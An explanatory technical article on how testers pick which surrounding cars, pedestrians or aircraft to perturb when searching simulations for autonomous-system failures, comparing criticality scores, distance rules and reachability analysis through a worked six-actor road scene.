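# Choosing which surrounding agents to perturb when searching for failures in crowded simulations

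## Why a failure search has to choose among the actors in a scene

Simulated failure search tests automated cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and other machines that must act among people and vehicles they do not control. Testers run the machine's software in simulated traffic, let a search program change how the surrounding traffic behaves, and look for changes that lead to a crash. Simulation suits the task because real crashes are rare and expensive, and staging them raises ethical problems, as Koren and Kochenderfer point out in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019).

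A search program can vary everything in a scene with one pedestrian on an empty street, but in a crowd the combinations multiply too fast. Testers therefore score the surrounding cars, pedestrians or drones and vary only the few that seem to matter. Their choice affects how much computing the search needs and which crashes it can find. Most published methods come from automated driving. Cars keep to lanes and follow shared rules, which probably makes it easier to guess which of them matter, so a guess that works on a road may fail for ships or drones.

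The *tested system*, called the *ego* in the driving literature, is the machine whose failures the testers are looking for. An *actor* is any other moving participant. A *disturbance* is a change the testers make to an actor's behaviour, such as harder braking or an earlier lane change.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The simulator contains the tested system and its surroundings. At each time step, the search program picks the disturbances, the simulator advances, and the tested system reacts. The simulator then reports how probable the disturbances were and whether a failure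 has occurred. If the run ends without a failure, the simulator also reports how close it came to one. The search program needs no access to the tested system's internals, so it can work on proprietary software.

Write s for the state of the simulation, x for the disturbances at one step, and E for the set of failure states, for instance all states in which the ego touches another car. Over n steps the search tries to

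maximise p(x₁ | s₀) × p(x₂ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ₋₁), subject to sₙ being in E.

Each factor is the probability of that step's disturbances given the state just before. The product matters because almost any vehicle will crash if the traffic around it behaves badly enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. A search that accepted any failure, however unlikely, could return that crash every time, and the designers would learn little from it.

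In the simulation used in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), each surrounding car has seven options every 0.18 seconds. It carries on undisturbed with probability 0.976, slows moderately with probability 0.01, and brakes hard with probability 0.001. The other four options are two strengths of speeding up, a change of turn signal and a change of intended turn. Suppose that over ten steps either one hard brake or two moderate ones would cause a crash. The hard brake has probability 0.976⁹ × 0.001, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴, and the two moderate ones have probability 0.976⁸ × 0.01², or about 8 × 10⁻⁵. A search for the most likely failure should therefore prefer the single hard brake. This ranking is only as reliable as the probabilities, which Corso and colleagues chose by hand because they lacked driving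 data.

The program finds such sequences by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. Lee and colleagues gave it a fixed bonus if the run ended in failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not, and the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at every earlier step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a program that maximises its total reward also maximises the product above, provided the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough that reaching a failure takes priority. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the sequences tried so far and devotes more runs to the promising branches. Given the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters, tree search found a growing number of near mid-air collisions, while random sampling found none.

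The method has known weaknesses even when the program may disturb every actor. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) that it needs accurate models of all the actors and can settle on a local optimum. Corso, Du and colleagues found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that it also tends to return unavoidable crashes and rediscover the same kinds of failure.

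*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision-avoidance system against several hostile ships at once. It distinguishes three aims: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen in ordinary operation (failure-probability estimation). Leaving an actor unperturbed matters little in falsification if the search can still find a crash another way, but it can make an estimated failure rate wrong. Testers address this problem with importance sampling, which over-samples rare events and then corrects for the over-sampling.

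### A scene with six actors

A small invented road scene lets us compare the scores by hand. The ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s in the right lane of two.

| Actor | Position relative to the ego | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A, a car | Same lane, 30 m ahead | 12 m/s |
| B, a car | Left lane, alongside | 15 m/s |
| C, a car | Same lane, ahead of A, 70 m from the ego | 12 m/s |
| D, an oncoming car | 180 m away | 15 m/s |
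| E, a pedestrian | 40 m ahead, 3 m to the side of the ego's path | Standing |
| F, a car | Following, 20 m behind | 15 m/s |

Suppose each actor has five options per step, such as no disturbance and four changes of movement, and the scene runs for ten steps. One actor then has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or almost ten million. Two actors have 5²⁰, about 10¹⁴, and six have 5⁶⁰, about 9 × 10⁴¹. A tester who does not know which two of the six to perturb can try all 15 pairs, for a total of about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sequences. The six-actor space is still about 6 × 10²⁶ times larger.

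Almost all of that reduction comes from disturbing only two actors at a time. Knowing which two reduces the search by a further factor of 15 at most, because six actors form only 15 pairs. If every failure of interest needed no more than two disturbed actors, a tester with six actors could skip the scoring and try every pair. Scoring is more useful in bigger crowds and for bigger groups, since thirty actors form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

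The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps as well as the number of actors. Ten steps cover only 1.8 seconds of traffic at Corso and colleagues' step length. Over fifty steps, a single car with their seven options per step has about 2 × 10⁴² possible sequences, more than the whole six-actor scene above.

These figures measure the size of the search space and don't directly predict running times, because real searches do not try every possibility. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, counted how many simulator steps a search needed to make a simple automated car hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. At every step, the search set six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's sensors. With one pedestrian starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane, tree search needed 4.9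 × 10⁸ steps. Adding a second pedestrian coming from the other side raised this to 1.6 × 10⁹, about three times as many. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, needed 8 × 10⁵ steps with one pedestrian and 10⁶ with two. For both methods, the number of steps grew far less than the size of the space. Starting the lone pedestrian 4 m away instead of 2 m cut the tree-search figure to 1.9 × 10⁶, so the pedestrian's starting position mattered far more than the presence of a second pedestrian. However, results with one or two pedestrians on an otherwise empty road are weak evidence about what happens with twenty actors.

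In the same experiment, disturbing an actor who was not needed also made the resulting failure less probable. In the two-pedestrian case, the car hit only one of them. Tree search drew a single random seed for the whole scene at each step, so it could not remove the bystander's unnecessary movements without also changing those of the pedestrian who was hit. The neural network could control the two separately and found a likelier crash.

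Crowding is an immediate problem for methods that visit every state. Corso and colleagues used dynamic programming, which starts from the failure states and works backwards to compute the chance of failure from every other state. They described each car by 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, which makes 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The method was feasible for two vehicles but intractable for more, so they split a five-vehicle scene into pairs of the ego and one other car, then recombined the results with learned weights to make up for interactions the pairs leave out.

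Some failures arise only from those interactions. Lee and colleagues also searched encounters between three aircraft. Collision-avoidance units exchange messages in pairs to agree which aircraft will climb and which will descend, and with three aircraft these messages can conflict. In several of the near-collisions the search found, all three pilots received the same climb instruction, and obeying it brought the aircraft closer together horizontally without separating them vertically. A search over two aircraft could not have found this failure. In their account of the formulation, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer write that testers commonly simplify a scene by limiting the number of other actors, and that this may remove the complexity that gives rise to rare but important failures.

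### Scores, rules and what happens to the rest

A compromise is to keep every actor in the scene and disturb only some. A *relevance score* is any number that ranks actors by how much the tester expects them to matter to a failure. One kind is a *criticality measure*, which measures how close a situation is to a collision. A *selection rule* uses the scores to choose which actors to disturb, such as the two with the highest scores. The rule may also work in stages. For example, *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that first creates one adversary and then perturbs a selected subset of the background vehicles.

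Much work on generating dangerous driving scenarios fixes one adversary before the search begins. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) defines a base scenario as a set of recorded trajectories, a map, an ego vehicle and one named adversary, and *RCG* (2025) adapts this definition. According to *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the adversary is usually the vehicle closest to the ego. The paper argues that this choice leaves failures that begin farther away under-explored. *AuthSim* (2025), however, switches attackers during training.

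The tester must also decide what the unselected actors do. *Hard pruning* fixes them to a recorded or default behaviour. If the rule picks A and E, then B, C, D and F carry on as normal, and the search can never find a crash that requires C to brake. *Soft pruning* lets the unselected actors vary as they do in ordinary traffic, so C may still brake, but the search does not steer it towards braking. Under Corso and colleagues' probabilities, C would brake hard at some point in about 1% of ten-step runs, and the crash would require it to do so at the right moment.

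To judge a rule, testers need to know which actors a failure required. A *minimal failure set* is a set of actors whose disturbance causes the failure, and from which no actor can be dropped without losing the failure. Suppose A brakes hard, and B slows and stays alongside the ego, blocking its escape into the left lane. If the ego crashes but neither disturbance alone would have caused the crash, the minimal failure set is {A, B}. Disturbing F too would make no difference, so {A, B, F} is not minimal. The set includes only actors that must be disturbed, so if B had blocked the lane by driving normally, the set would be {A}.

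*Selection recall* is the share of known failures for which the rule selects every actor in a minimal failure set. Suppose the scene has two known failures, the one that needs A and B and another in which E steps into the road. A rule that selects A and E catches the second but gets no credit for the first, because it leaves out B, so its selection recall is one half. The measure covers only known failures, so missing an undiscovered one doesn't lower it.

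### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A relevance score may reflect which actors are dangerous now, which could become dangerous if disturbed, or which affect what the tested system does. These criteria pick out different actors in the six-actor scene. A is mildly dangerous now because the ego is gaining on it at 3 m/s in the same lane. E is harmless while it stands still but could become dangerous if it moves, because it is only 3 m from the ego's path. C may never come near the ego because A is between them, but if C brakes, A must brake, and then the ego must brake or change lanes. B also affects what the ego does, because it determines whether the ego can change lanes.

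The driving literature does not always distinguish these roles. *KG-ASG* (2026) criticizes methods with several adversaries for often failing to separate the vehicle responsible for the final conflict from vehicles that only block, apply pressure or shift the timing. A score based on closeness will tend to find the vehicle in the final conflict and miss the others, even when the minimal failure set contains them.

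Stoler and colleagues measure two of the effects separately, but they use the result to choose among possible behaviours of their one adversary, not to rank actors. Their closeness score is exp(−d/8), where d is the smallest distance between adversary and ego during the run. Their score for changed behaviour is 1 − exp(−m/8), where m is the sum, over all time steps, of the distance between the ego's position and its position in the previous run. A car like C that gets no closer to the ego than 40 m but shifts the ego's positions by a total of 24 m scores 0.007 for closeness and 0.95 for changed behaviour. Stoler and colleagues then add the two scores, so the total does not distinguish a car that nearly hit the ego from one that made it swerve.

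A failure search needs to identify actors that, when disturbed alone or together with others, make a *probable* failure reachable. A large effect on the ego's behaviour doesn't guarantee this, because the actor may only make the ego more cautious. Nor does being one step from a collision, because causing it may take a very improbable disturbance.

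## Time-to-collision, distance and related measures

Engineers counted near-misses on ordinary roads long before anyone tested automated cars, because accidents alone provided too little data. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) traces the practice to General Motors in 1968 and the first formal measures to the 1970s. Many of these measures need only positions and speeds, which any simulator supplies, so they are convenient relevance scores. But they come from research on human drivers, and Westhofen and colleagues advise care in adapting them to automated driving.

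### Time-to-collision

For two vehicles in the same lane, *time-to-collision* is the gap between them divided by the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's. For example, if the ego is 30 m behind vehicle A and gains on it at 3 m/s, the time-to-collision is 10 s. If the speeds are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if the leader is faster, the result is negative. By convention, the value is infinite in both cases, because the vehicles will never meet at their current speeds.

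Westhofen and colleagues give a more general definition. It starts from a motion model, which is any rule that predicts where each actor will be after t seconds. If d(t) is the predicted distance between two actors, then

time-to-collision = the smallest t ≥ 0 for which d(t) = 0, or infinity if there is none.

This version also covers bends and crossings, but its value depends heavily on the motion model. A common model treats each vehicle as a point moving at constant velocity. At a crossroads, this makes the value infinite for most pairs of vehicles, because two points on crossing paths hardly ever reach the crossing at the same instant. Giving the vehicles their true size helps, as does predicting several paths for each. Even then, a small change in one car's heading may remove the predicted collision, and the value jumps from a few seconds to infinity although the danger has barely changed.

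In the six-actor scene, the tester has to decide whether sideways position counts. If every actor stays in its lane, time-to-collision is 10 s for A, 70/3 = 23.3 s for C, and infinite for the rest. If the tester ignores lanes and places everyone on a single line along the road, E comes first with 40/15 = 2.7 s, followed by D with 180/30 = 6 s, then A and C with the same values as before. F's time-to-collision is still infinite because it travels at the ego's speed.

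Both choices are defensible. Respecting lanes assumes that nobody leaves their lane, and ignoring lanes assumes that a sideways gap gives no protection. But a tester who perturbs the top two actors would pick A and C if lanes are respected, and E and D if they are ignored. Neither list includes B, which needs only one lane change to hit the ego. B's time-to-collision is infinite when lanes are respected. When lanes are ignored, B has no gap and no closing speed, so the formula gives 0/0, and a program that skips undefined values will skip B.

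### What the related measures add

*Time headway* is the time a vehicle needs to reach the point where the vehicle in front is now. For the ego behind A, it is 30/15 = 2 s. Headway stays finite at equal speeds, so it can be used to identify a car that follows too closely without closing the gap. F is 20/15 ≈ 1.3 s behind the ego, the shortest headway in the scene. Several countries use headway in driving recommendations and as a threshold for fines.

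*Required deceleration* is how hard the ego would have to brake to avoid the collision. If the leader holds its speed, it equals the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. For A it is 3²/(2 × 30) = 0.15 m/s², which is very light braking. For E, with lanes ignored, it is 15²/(2 × 40) = 2.8 m/s². Dividing required deceleration by the hardest braking available gives the *brake threat number*, and a value of 1 or more means that braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The ego in *AuthSim* can brake at up to 4 m/s², so E's brake threat number would be 0.7.

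The same limit gives the *time to brake*, the latest moment at which full braking still works. It is the time-to-collision minus the closing speed divided by twice the maximum deceleration. E's 2.7 s shrinks to 0.8 s. (*AuthSim* prints this formula with a plus sign, which is correct only if the closing speed counts as negative.)

*Post-encroachment time*, which suits crossing paths, is the time between one actor leaving a shared patch of road and the other entering it. Suppose E runs across at 2.5 m/s and must cover 5 m to clear the ego's 2 m wide path. E is clear after 5/2.5 = 2 s and the ego arrives after 2.7 s, so the post-encroachment time is 0.7 s. It can be calculated only after both have passed, so it is useful for grading a finished run but not for ranking actors beforehand. A predictive version compares the expected arrival times at the point where the two paths cross, but E has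 no path while it stands still.

None of these measures accounts for how severe the crash would be. *Delta-v*, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision, does so by including mass. When two equally heavy cars collide, each changes speed by half the difference in their velocities, so hitting A would change the ego's speed by 1.5 m/s and hitting D head-on by 15 m/s. Under one formula in the review, the chance of a death is about (delta-v/31.74)⁴, which is 5% for D and five in a million for A. The *conflict index* combines the energy of a hypothetical collision with post-encroachment time.

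*Field measures* surround each object with a potential that rises more steeply closer to the object, and add the potentials together. A tester can use each actor's contribution as its relevance score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the contribution is mass times speed divided by distance. If all the cars have the same mass and B is one lane width (3.5 m) away, B scores almost six times as much as the next car, F. E scores zero because it is standing still. Westhofen and colleagues point out that nearly all the properties of such a measure depend on the functions its designer picks.

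| Actor | Time-to-collision, lanes respected | Time-to-collision, lanes ignored | Time headway | Required deceleration, lanes ignored | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 10 s | 2.0 s | 0.15 m/s² | 30 m |
| B | Infinite | Undefined | None | Undefined | 3.5 m |
| C | 23.3 s | 23.3 s | 4.7 s | 0.06 m/s² | 70 m |
| D | Infinite | 6 s | None | Braking is not enough | 180 m |
| E | Infinite | 2.7 s | None | 2.8 m/s² | 40 m |
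| F | Infinite | Infinite | 1.3 s | 0 | 20 m |

Distance ranks B and F first. Distance and the two versions of time-to-collision therefore pick three pairs that share no agents and together include every agent in the scene. Of the two known failures in the earlier example, one required disturbing both A and B, and the other required disturbing only E. The rule that picks E and D finds the second failure, so its selection recall is one half. The other two rules find neither failure.

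### Matching the measure to the traffic

Westhofen and colleagues assessed 43 measures for an automated car turning left across the path of an oncoming one. They eliminated time headway and five others because these mainly serve car-following or motorway traffic. They eliminated time-to-collision and seven related measures because simple motion models often predict no collision at a junction. They also eliminated *worst-time-to-collision*, the shortest time over all the paths that both vehicles could take, because it could not distinguish harmless passing from a close encounter. They excluded field measures because their validity was too uncertain. Fourteen measures remained, including required deceleration, brake threat number, post-encroachment time and the conflict index.

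These verdicts are mostly expert judgement, and Westhofen and colleagues call for experiments to confirm or refute them. They also concern a different task, ranking versions of a scene with two vehicles. Post-encroachment time did well there, but a tester can't use it to choose among actors because it can only be measured after the encounter. The objection to time-to-collision also applies here, since a score that is infinite for most actors cannot rank them.

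Ships and drones have no lanes, so neither lane setting has an obvious equivalent for them. The *distance of closest encounter*, the smallest predicted distance between two actors, may transfer more easily because it does not need a predicted collision. In the road scene it is zero for A and C, about 3 m for E and 3.5 m for B, so B now gets a useful score. Westhofen and colleagues rejected this measure for the left turn because it takes too little account of the turning car's own state, such as its speed.

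### Present motion and disturbed motion

Westhofen and colleagues define criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". A failure search changes the situation by perturbing agents, so a score based on their present motion describes a future that will not occur.

If A brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 18 m, 48 m ahead of the ego's current position. An ego that did not react would hit it after 3.2 s instead of 10 s, and the deceleration the ego needs rises from 0.15 to 2.3 m/s². If B moves over by 3.5 m in a smooth 6-second lane change while staying level with the ego, and both cars are 2 m wide, they touch after about 2.8 s. B's score then drops from infinity to roughly the same value as E's.

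There is still some reason to start with actors on a collision course. A search for probable failures should favour mild disturbances, and a car that is already closing in may need only a mild one. This argument works for A, which becomes steadily more dangerous as it brakes harder, but not for B, whose lane change creates a new conflict.

Results from *AuthSim* suggest that actors like B matter a great deal. *AuthSim* compared five ways of generating crashes on a simulated three-lane motorway. In all five, lane changes by other vehicles accounted for more than 75% of the valid collisions, meaning those in which the ego ran into someone else. That share partly reflects the set-up, since changing lanes was one of the few things an attacker could do. Other tested systems might also fail differently.

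This objection applies less when time-to-collision is used as a reward during the search, because the simulator recalculates it from motion that the disturbances have already changed. In *AuthSim*, attackers trained on this reward produced 222 valid collisions in 1,000 runs, compared with 205 for those trained on required deceleration and 162 for those trained on time to brake. However, the lane changes they learned began on average only 4.6 m from the ego and half a second before impact. Rewarding a short time-to-collision seems to encourage crashes that the ego could hardly avoid.

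### Choosing by distance

The simplest rule uses distance, which requires no prediction, and disturbs any agent within a fixed neighbourhood of the ego vehicle. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Nalic, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. It links Vissim, a traffic simulator, to CarMaker, which simulates the ego vehicle and its sensors. Vissim's drivers make too few mistakes to cause many crashes, so the method makes nearby vehicles perform braking or cut-in manoeuvres modelled on Austrian motorway accidents from 2009 to 2018.

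For braking, the method divides the road ahead into three bands that begin at the distances the ego covers in 2, 4 and 6 seconds, which are 30, 60 and 90 m at 15 m/s. A braking event requires a vehicle in one of these bands in the ego's lane, and vehicles beside it in the same band may brake too. In the six-actor scene, C would be eligible at 70 m, but A would not, because it is exactly 30 m away, the rule requires more than 30 m, and the ego is getting closer. A separate rule makes vehicles that are passing the ego cut in, with at least five minutes between events. B could qualify if it drew ahead, but neither rule would make it slow down and stay alongside to block the ego's escape.

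Across 5,000 simulated kilometres, the method produced 625 collisions. Nalic and colleagues give two different figures for collisions in ordinary traffic, 59 in the text and 0 in the table. The number of situations they class as very critical rose from 298 to 2,157. Disturbing nearby vehicles clearly causes more crashes, but they did not compare distance with another way of choosing vehicles, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether distance was a good guide.

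Rempe, Philion and colleagues, in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022), made the choice during the search instead. They objected that methods with a few pre-chosen adversaries leave the other traffic unable to react. Their system, STRIVE, adjusts all the surrounding vehicles at once, using a model of normal traffic learned from recorded driving. If dᵢₜ is the distance between vehicle i and the ego's predicted position at time t, STRIVE tries to make this sum small:

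Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ × dᵢₜ², where δᵢₜ = exp(−dᵢₜ) / Σⱼ Σₛ exp(−dⱼₛ).

The weights δ add up to 1 over all vehicles and times, and the closest approach gets the largest weight. This is called a soft minimum. Vehicles share the weight only when they are at nearly the same distance. With two vehicles at a single instant, 4 m and 5 m from the ego, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, but at 4 m and 10 m they are 0.998 and 0.002. In the six-actor scene, B would get practically all the weight at the start, since F, the next-closest vehicle, is 20 m away.

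STRIVE also penalises unusual driving, and multiplies each vehicle's penalty by one minus its total weight. B could therefore drive very unusually with almost no penalty, while the others would have to stay close to normal traffic. This resembles soft pruning, except that the selected vehicle can change as the distances change. It may also reinforce an early choice, because a vehicle that starts close is penalised less and so can move closer still.

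STRIVE made a simple rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of the selected scenes, compared with 1.2% when the traffic was left alone. A further search found a way for the ego to avoid the collision in 86.8% of these crashes. Rempe and colleagues also built a rival method with one pre-chosen adversary and ran it against a replay of the ego's recorded driving. Where both methods caused a crash, 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes were avoidable, compared with 73.4% of the rival's. The rival also lacked the learned traffic model, so the advantage may have little to do with how STRIVE picks its adversary.

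Crashes from behind were unavoidable more often than other crashes, because the following driver was usually at fault. This is a problem for ranking agents by distance alone, which puts F second in our scene. F can easily hit the ego, but the crash may not be evidence of how well the ego drives.

### What later methods changed

*SafeMVDrive* (2025) compared several ways to choose an adversary on 250 scenes, after labelling every vehicle that could collide with the ego. Only 53% of the vehicles that the closest-vehicle rule picked could do so, but the rule found 86% of those that could. A model that interprets camera images was right in 75% of its picks and found 68% of the vehicles that could collide. The model had the best combined score, but distance might still be better for a failure search, since a wrong pick wastes some runs while a missed vehicle can leave a failure undiscovered. The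 labels cover only vehicles that can hit the ego themselves, so a high score is little evidence that a method finds cars that contribute to a failure by blocking the ego's way.

Other methods also use distance but rely on it less. *RCG* uses it to choose a path for the adversary. For each candidate path, it averages the smallest distances to the ego's paths in earlier runs, keeps the closest candidates, and compares their behaviour with real crashes. Unlike current distance, this average reflects how the ego has driven. *CCFM* (2026) chooses the adversary and the type of collision together. Its score combines the vehicles' closeness with how well their positions and their relationship on the road network fit that type.

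*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) feeds 13 features, including distance and time-to-collision, to a trained classifier that rescores every vehicle at each step. A vehicle becomes the new adversary only after it has ranked first for several steps in a row, so a brief change in geometry does not change the choice. This could allow B to replace A if B began to drift towards the ego's lane, though the classifier would still have to detect the danger from B's present motion.

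*KG-ASG* handles the blocking car more directly. It picks a primary adversary, then assigns supporting roles to other vehicles without ranking them by how likely they are to hit the ego. In the six-actor scene, A could be the primary adversary and B the car that closes off the left lane, a pair that none of the simple rankings above would have produced.

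## Reachability: ruling out actors that cannot arrive in time

Reachability analysis uses limits on acceleration and steering to compute everywhere an actor could go if a tester perturbed it. The tester can then leave out any actor that could not reach the ego before the run ends. Under certain conditions, leaving out that actor is guaranteed not to miss any crash with it. None of the scores in the previous section gives this guarantee.

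### Reachable sets

An actor's *reachable set* at time t contains every state (position, heading and speed) that it can be in after t seconds without exceeding its limits. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) gives a step-by-step formula:

Rᵢ = (A Rᵢ₋₁ ⊕ B U) ∩ X.

R₀ is the actor's measured state, and U is the set of accelerations it can choose. The matrices A and B turn a state and an acceleration into the next state, and X contains the permitted states, such as those below a top speed. The symbol ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. Adding the vehicle's outline to the positions in Rᵢ gives its *occupancy*, all the road it might cover at step i.

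F starts 20 m behind the ego at 15 m/s. If cars can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², F covers 14 m in 3 s if it brakes to a standstill and 58.5 m if it accelerates throughout. Its front is then between 6 m behind the ego's starting point and 38.5 m ahead of it.

Exact reachable sets have awkward shapes, so many methods use an *over-approximation*, a larger and simpler set that contains the true one. This is safe for ruling actors out, because if two larger sets do not overlap, the true sets inside them cannot overlap either. However, it fails to rule out some harmless actors. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) assumes that a vehicle can accelerate equally hard in every direction. After t seconds, the vehicle must be inside a disc of radius ½at², centred on the point it would have reached at constant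 velocity. With the paper's acceleration limit of a = 10 m/s², the radius is 45 m after 3 s and 180 m after 6 s.

On a real road, each actor's starting state is also uncertain. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) adds sets for vehicles that might be hidden from the sensors. A tester in simulation avoids this problem because the simulator holds the exact state of every actor.

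### The exclusion rule in the six-actor scene

The rule is to drop an actor if its occupancy never overlaps the ego's at the same moment within the horizon, the length of time the tester considers. Timing matters because two cars can safely cross the same patch of road several seconds apart.

Suppose first that the ego holds its speed and lane, covering 45 m in 3 s, and that cars can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s². If A brakes fully, it stops 39 m ahead of the ego's starting point, and the ego gets there after 2.6 s. B can close its 1.5 m sideways gap in 1 s. E, running at 2.5 m/s as before, reaches the ego's path after 1.2 s, and the ego arrives after 2.7 s. C, D and F cannot make contact within 3 s. C would stop at least 79 m ahead, beyond the 45 m the ego covers. D and the ego together cover only 103.5 m of the 180 m between them, and F closes only 13.5 m of its 20 m gap. A 3 s horizon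 therefore keeps only A, B and E.

That selection contains every actor needed for both known failures in the earlier example, so its selection recall is 1. It has three actors instead of two, so comparing it with the earlier rules is a little unfair. At 6 s, the rule keeps all six actors.

| Actor | Earliest contact if the ego holds its speed and lane | Earliest contact if the ego may brake, accelerate or steer |
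|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 s | 2.1 s |
| B | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| C | 5.3 s | 3.8 s |
| D | 4.8 s | 4.2 s |
| E | 2.7 s | 2.2 s |
| F | 3.7 s | 1.9 s |

The right-hand column is similar to the worst-time-to-collision from the previous section. That measure doesn't single out close encounters, but this matters less here because the tester uses the number only to decide which actors to keep.

The table also shows how quickly the rule becomes less useful as the horizon grows. The distance an actor can gain by accelerating grows with the square of the time, so doubling the horizon quadruples that distance. At the step length Corso and colleagues used, ten steps last 1.8 s, and only B could touch the ego in that time. Fifty steps last 9 s, and all six actors could. The rule therefore excludes the most actors in short runs, where there is less to search anyway, and may exclude none in long ones.

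### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee has four premises:

1. The failure is physical contact between the ego and the actor that the tester wants to drop.
2. The assumed limits on motion hold.
3. The horizon lasts until the end of the run.
4. The ego's reachable set covers everything the ego might do.

The rule excludes C at 3 s because C cannot touch the ego by then, but C can still make A brake, and the ego may then hit A. The ego might also run off the road while avoiding another actor, without touching any vehicle. If the search can falsify the ego's sensor measurements, as in Koren and colleagues' pedestrian experiment, an error in D's apparent position might make the ego brake while D is still far away.

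Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* that checking each actor alone with the ego is enough. Any crash involves the ego and some particular actor, and the controls of those two are enough to show that the crash is possible. Other traffic will usually make contact harder. The argument holds unless other actors extend the range of motion of that actor, for instance by shunting it forward from behind. But it only guarantees that the check keeps the actor that hits the ego, and a minimal failure set may contain others. In our scene, the rule keeps B because B could hit the ego, regardless of whether B blocks the left lane.

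The limits on motion are easier to guarantee in a simulation than on a road, because the tester decides how hard the disturbed actors may brake or steer. But a search can wrongly rule out an actor if the reachable sets assume tighter limits than the search allows. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) narrows the sets to fit a vehicle's recent behaviour, and 89.13% of its 1,500 predicted sets contained the vehicle's planned position. The share fell from 100% one step ahead to 76.67% ten steps ahead, and the errors occurred mainly when the vehicle changed manoeuvre. The paper describes these errors as tolerable because a planner keeps updating its predictions. They matter more in a failure search, because its disturbances are often changes of manoeuvre and an actor ruled out at the start may not be reconsidered.

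The selection can differ even among plausible acceleration limits. Topan and colleagues let the other vehicle brake or accelerate at up to 4.5 m/s². If we use those limits in the six-actor scene and the ego holds its speed, A needs 16 m to stop and comes to rest 46 m ahead of the ego's starting position, just beyond the 45 m the ego covers in 3 s. F can now gain 20.25 m, just enough to reach the ego. The rule therefore drops A and keeps B, E and F.

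A horizon shorter than the run can permanently exclude an actor from the search. Suppose the tester reapplies the rule at every step but always looks 3 s ahead. F needs 3.7 s to catch an ego that holds its speed, so the rule leaves F undisturbed. F stays 20 m behind, and every later check gives the same result, however long the run lasts. The tester can avoid this by using the time left in the run as the horizon, which still lets the search drop actors as the end approaches.

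Finally, the ego might not hold its speed. If it brakes fully, it stops after 14 m, and F can hit it within 1.9 s, so F returns to the selection even at a 3 s horizon. If the ego can brake, accelerate or steer within the physical limits, the selection contains A, B, E and F at 3 s, and all six actors at any horizon above 4.2 s. A search for the ego's mistakes should not shrink the ego's reachable set by assuming that it drives sensibly, because that could exclude the mistakes the search is meant to find. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a method by Lyssenko and colleagues that makes this kind of assumption. It assumes the automated vehicle stays in its lane and uses the map to limit its reachable set, which may be reasonable for other purposes.

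### Zones built to judge perception

Most methods that use reachability to decide which objects matter were built to evaluate perception, the part of an automated car that detects its surroundings, by determining which detection errors could be dangerous. They were not designed to choose actors to perturb, so their results show how many objects reachability can rule out but not how many failures a search limited to the remaining actors would find.

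Topan and colleagues define a *perception zone* as the region where detection must work well. They call it complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains nothing else. They treat completeness as essential, whereas an unsound zone only makes the test of the detector stricter. In a failure search, an incomplete rule can still make the tester miss crashes, but soundness also matters because an unsound rule keeps so many actors that the tester saves little computing.

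They tested their zone on false detections, where the software reports a vehicle that isn't there. A false detection counted as dangerous if the ego could collide with the imagined vehicle even while braking at 3.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. The imagined vehicle could accelerate and steer freely within its limits, and the ego could steer freely while it braked. The horizon was the time the ego needed to stop, which was 4.8 s at 15 m/s.

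Of 4,644 false detections in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, the zone kept 35. A circle with a radius based on the ego's stopping distance kept 305 or 327 (two of the paper's tables disagree). The circle also missed 13 of the 35 that the zone kept, which is a more serious problem for anyone who selects by distance. An oncoming vehicle can start outside the ego's stopping distance and still reach the ego in time.

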